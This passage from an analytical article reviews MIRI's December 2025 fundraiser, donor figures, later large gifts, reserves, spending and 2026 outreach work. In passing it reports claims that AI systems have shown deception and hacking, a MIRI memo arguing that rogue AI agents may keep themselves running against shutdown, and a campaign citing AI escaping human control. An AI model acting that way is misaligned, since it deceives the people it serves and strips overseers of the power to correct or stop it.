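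He also doubted that past projects could help anyone evaluate future ones, because MIRI's people had changed and it intended to try new things. He has a point. MIRI had dissolved its agent foundations team, according to Mowshowitz, and that earlier success is therefore weak evidence of what a communications team would do in 2026. But if we discount old failures for this reason, we must also discount old successes, which leaves the book as the main evidence about MIRI's prospects.

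Even someone who supports risky experiments and expects most to fail needs a list of the projects MIRI tried, what they cost and how valuable the successes were. MIRI's accounts and its 2026 budget break down spending by broad category, which is more than the first reader's complaint implied, but they do not connect that spending to particular projects.

Other readers questioned MIRI's forecasting. One quoted Clara Collier's review of the book in *Asterisk*, which describes the authors as "persistently unable to update their priors". Yudkowsky had once doubted neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and later admitted his mistake. Yet Collier thought MIRI's central argument had not changed, even though the technology had. The reader wanted to know why, and thought MIRI's request called for close scrutiny because the $6M–$10M might otherwise help the world's poorest people.

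The same reader also recalled that around 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still thought symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules and logic, was a more likely route to general intelligence. Another user cited a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky rejected that approach. In January 2026 the reader found the old comments and admitted misremembering important details.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an older post on the same forum, makes a narrower criticism. It argues that nobody in the early to mid-2000s could reasonably have been very confident that AI would advance extremely fast once it reached a certain level, because the arguments for this had significant gaps.

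Sabien replied that MIRI's case had never depended on the type of AI, because any system powerful enough to do what people most want from it would be very hard to make safe. He said neural networks made this harder because their builders understand them less well. He compared the problem to playing against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. People can predict that it will win even though they can't reliably predict its moves. He added that AI systems had begun to show the deception and hacking that MIRI had warned about.

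Another user objected that the book's claim is much more specific than "powerful AI would be hard to make safe." An unsafe AI might strike a deal with humanity, or have no goals of its own and remain a tool. Ruling out such outcomes requires knowledge of how real systems work, so MIRI's past predictions about those systems matter.

The disagreement depends on whether the argument for extinction holds for every kind of AI. If it does, Yudkowsky's mistake about neural networks does little to weaken it. The chess comparison cannot settle this, because it applies only if people and AI will be opponents, which is part of what the critics dispute.

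## What was raised, and the larger gifts that followed

MIRI's campaign raised $3,402,437, or 57% of its $6M target. Donors gave $1,802,437, which was 41% of the $4.4M MIRI had sought from them, and SFF supplied the full $1.6M match. The donors' own gifts are the better measure of the response because the match had a fixed limit. MIRI announced the result on 8 June 2026, more than five months after the deadline. One sentence of the announcement gives the total as $3,409,437, which is $7,000 more than the sum of the gifts and the match.

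### A slow start and a late rush

For most of December, MIRI looked likely to miss out on most of the match. Late in the month its public tally was $547,024, half of it matching money. One supporter calculated that at this pace donors would have given $368,000 by the deadline, enough to claim less than a quarter of what SFF had offered. Supporters also wondered why MIRI was doing so little to promote the campaign. MIRI's accounts support that impression, since it spent $86,223 on fundraising in all of 2025, including only $101 on advertising.

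Judging by the supporter's arithmetic, the tally was from about 23 December. MIRI later counted $514,853 in donations before 25 December, nearly twice what the tally implied. People may have given some of the difference in the day or two after the tally, but the tally probably also missed some earlier gifts, since it could not include checks still in the mail.

Donors gave the other $1,287,584, or 71% of the total, from 25 December on, including $582,427 on 31 December. At the end of 30 December MIRI was still at least $380,000 short of claiming the full match, so getting all of it depended on the last day's gifts. The match and the chance to deduct a gift from that year's US taxes both expired that night, so it is hard to know how much of the rush SFF's offer caused. MIRI's largest gift of the 2017 campaign, from Buterin, also came near the end.

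By January 2026 MIRI had counted just over $1.6M in donations. It later added about $200,000 from pledges, checks mailed before the deadline, contributions from donors' employers, and grants from donor-advised funds, which are accounts that people pay into and distribute to charities later. This money arrived in the first three months of 2026, but MIRI counted it toward December because it uses accrual accounting, which can record a gift before the cash arrives.

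### Who gave

About 350 donors took part, again counting all anonymous donors as one. Of these, 155 had given before and provided 62% of the money, an average of about $7,200 each. The other 195 were new and gave an average of about $3,500 each. Around 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more.

Some people who had paid for MIRI's alignment research were evidently willing to fund communications and governance too, but not many. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports 745 contributors in 2017 alone, nearly five times the 155 who returned in December 2025. Many of the missing donors may have lost touch during six years without a campaign, so their absence is poor evidence that they dislike the new strategy. MIRI also did not report how many of the 155 first gave before the strategy changed.

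More than half of the donors were new, at the end of a year in which the book had brought MIRI far more attention than usual. MIRI did not publicly ask or report what had brought them. The group of 195 people is small compared with the millions of views MIRI's interviews received, but MIRI gave those interviews to warn the public, not to find donors.

### Comparison with earlier campaigns

As MIRI said, this was its largest fundraiser ever if matching is counted, with a total 36% higher than in 2017. But matching supplied 47% of the money in 2025 and at most 12% in 2017. MIRI (2017) said during the earlier campaign that its running total included the poker players' match of up to $300,000. Excluding matching, donors gave at least $2,204,625 in 2017, which is 22% more than in 2025.

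| Campaign | Donors | Total with matching | Donors' own gifts | Own gifts per donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 358 | $2.50M | $2.20M | $6,200 |
| 2018 | 348 | $0.95M | about $0.60M | $1,700 |
| 2019 | at least 259 | $0.60M | $0.56M–$0.60M | $2,100–$2,300 |
| 2025 | about 350 | $3.40M | $1.80M | $5,100 |

The 2019 figure is a range because it is unclear whether MIRI counted Facebook's match in its total. US consumer prices rose by roughly 30% between the 2017 and 2025 campaigns, so the 2017 total would be worth about $3.3M in 2025 dollars, nearly the same as the record 2025 total.

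Cryptocurrency accounted for two thirds of the 2017 campaign, leaving about $850,000 in ordinary money. In all of 2025, MIRI received only $118,510 in cryptocurrency, so at least $1.68M of the December donations came in other forms. That is about twice the 2017 figure, or about 50% more after inflation. The comparison is not exact, because people can sell cryptocurrency and donate the proceeds, but it suggests that MIRI's ordinary support had grown since 2017 and that the cryptocurrency boom that year had made the old record unusually hard to beat. MIRI noted that cryptocurrency markets were down for much of the last quarter of 2025 and that this may have reduced donations.

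The number of donors was almost the same as in 2017 and 2018. The number who gave $5,000 or more was also almost the same, with at least 46 in MIRI's 2017 campaign.

### The gifts of early 2026

Having missed its target, MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. In January an anonymous donor approached MIRI and offered $2.9M to complete the $6M target. MIRI had counted about $3.2M by then, including the match, so the offer slightly exceeded the gap. With donations that MIRI added later, the campaign and this gift totaled $6.3M.

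The donor probably made the money in cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, which describes everyone who has given at least $500,000, includes an anonymous investor in Ethereum's currency who gave in 2026. This person is listed between Buterin, who has given $5.4M, and Tallinn, who has given $1.6M in his own name, so a gift of $2.9M would fit if MIRI ordered the list by size.

Shortly afterward, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10M. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and, with his wife Cari Tuna, started Good Ventures, the foundation that funds Open Philanthropy's grants. His gift is the second largest MIRI has announced, after a $15.6M cryptocurrency donation in 2021, and is more than five times what the 350 donors gave in December.

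MIRI thanked Moskovitz but did not explain why he gave or whether he attached conditions. His foundation had funded MIRI earlier, when MIRI worked mainly on alignment research. The new gift could mean that he favors the turn to policy and communications, or that he trusts the people at MIRI to choose their work. A gift of this size is strong evidence that he wants MIRI to continue, but weaker evidence about which of its projects he values.

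It is also unclear how much the fundraiser contributed to these gifts. The anonymous donor set out to make up the fundraiser's shortfall, so the campaign at least influenced the amount. The only connection MIRI reported for Moskovitz's gift is that it came soon after. One supporter had speculated in December that MIRI might have funders waiting in case the campaign failed, but MIRI's account suggests otherwise, since it was preparing for a year of fundraising when the anonymous donor approached it.

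The campaign and the two gifts together brought in $16.3M. Moskovitz and the anonymous donor gave 79% of it, SFF 10%, and everyone else 11%.

### Reserves and runway

MIRI had $12,148,369 in financial assets at the end of 2025, according to accounts its auditors signed on 15 July 2026. Without the December donations, it would have had $10.3M, close to the $10M it had predicted in its appeal. MIRI spent more than it had forecast, but its investments returned $1,788,151, almost exactly as much as donors gave in the campaign.

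Most of SFF's match is missing from MIRI's 2025 accounts. MIRI recorded $2,289,956 in contributions and grants, of which less than $490,000 came from sources other than the December donations. The table therefore adds the whole match separately, which could overstate the later rows by up to the amount from those other sources. It excludes spending and investment returns in 2026.

| | Reserves | Years at $8M | Years at $10M |
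|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 without the December donations | $10.3M | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| With the December donations | $12.1M | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| With SFF's match | $13.7M | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| With the anonymous gift | $16.6M | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| With Moskovitz's gift | $26.6M | 3.3 | 2.7 |

The campaign alone left MIRI about $2.3M short of two years of reserves at its median budget for 2026. The anonymous gift closed that gap. Moskovitz's gift took MIRI well past its goal, and would have let it plan to spend about $13M a year and still hold two years of reserves.

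MIRI wrote that its reserves had "roughly tripled", but $26.6M is only 2.6 times the $10.3M it started with. The claim fits better as a comparison with what MIRI would otherwise have had by the spring. At $8M a year, it would have spent about $2.7M by the end of April 2026, leaving $7.7M without the new money and about $24M with it, a little over three times as much.

### What MIRI has spent the money on

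The 2025 accounts also provide some information that donors did not have during the appeal. Outreach spending more than doubled that year to $3,804,017, half of all spending. Research spending, which includes most governance work, fell by 46% to $1,759,293. Compared with these figures, MIRI's 2026 budget looks less like an expansion of communications than it did in the appeal. The $3.2M planned for Outreach was less than MIRI spent on it in 2025, while the $2.3M planned for Research was about 30% more.

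Much of the Outreach spending was for the book, though MIRI did not list the book's cost separately. Outreach spending grew by $2.05M in the year the book was published. That year's total included $988,832 for contractors and $350,208 for advertising, while the whole organization had spent only $250 on advertising in 2024. Book sales and royalties brought in $377,593, so the book's net cost was probably above $1M.

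Some donors still paid for particular research. At the end of 2025 MIRI held $192,911 that donors had reserved for an "Eisenstat Research Program", presumably the work of Sam Eisenstat, a researcher it had hired in 2017. MIRI could use almost everything else it held as it chose.

As planned, MIRI responded to the news more often in 2026. Its writers and analysts started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. MIRI also published memos for policymakers, including a collection of Chinese statements in favor of international cooperation on AI and a note on an OpenAI model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In a later memo, MIRI argued that people may soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI agent, because such agents will be able to keep themselves running. In March, its governance staff published a report on how countries could verify an agreement about AI development.

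The most ambitious project for the general public, *Do not accept*, came in November. It is a film and website that MIRI made with the agency Don't Panic. The site presents the race to superintelligence as a set of terms and conditions that AI companies have imposed on everyone. The terms include AI systems escaping human control and companies breaking their safety promises, and the site cites recent cases as evidence. Visitors can then sign a refusal. MIRI planned to show the film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York. The project departed from MIRI's plan to produce less new material in 2026, though MIRI had also promised a range of experiments.

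Some people who share MIRI's concerns doubted the film would help. In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) objected that it never defines superintelligence or explains why superintelligence would threaten everything people love. Viewers already agree that extinction would be bad, rcc argued, so making them feel this changes nothing unless the film also connects extinction to AI. Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and have seen murderous machines in films, and that some respond better when the feeling comes before the argument. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because its absence suggests that few people care.

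None of them had data on how the film affected its intended audience, and people who already know the arguments would find it hard to guess. MIRI had wanted to hire someone to measure the results of projects like this campaign. It has not published what the campaign cost. It expects to release its 2026 accounts in late 2027, and until then donors cannot check how much of the new money has gone to advertising, staff or governance research.

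By 3 December 2026 MIRI had not announced another fundraiser, although the previous one had opened on 1 December 2025. MIRI has little financial reason to hurry. If it spends $8M in 2026 and receives nothing more, it will end the year with about $18.6M, enough for 2.3 years at that rate. If its spending has grown to $10M, it will have $16.6M, enough for 1.7 years, and will be below its goal again.
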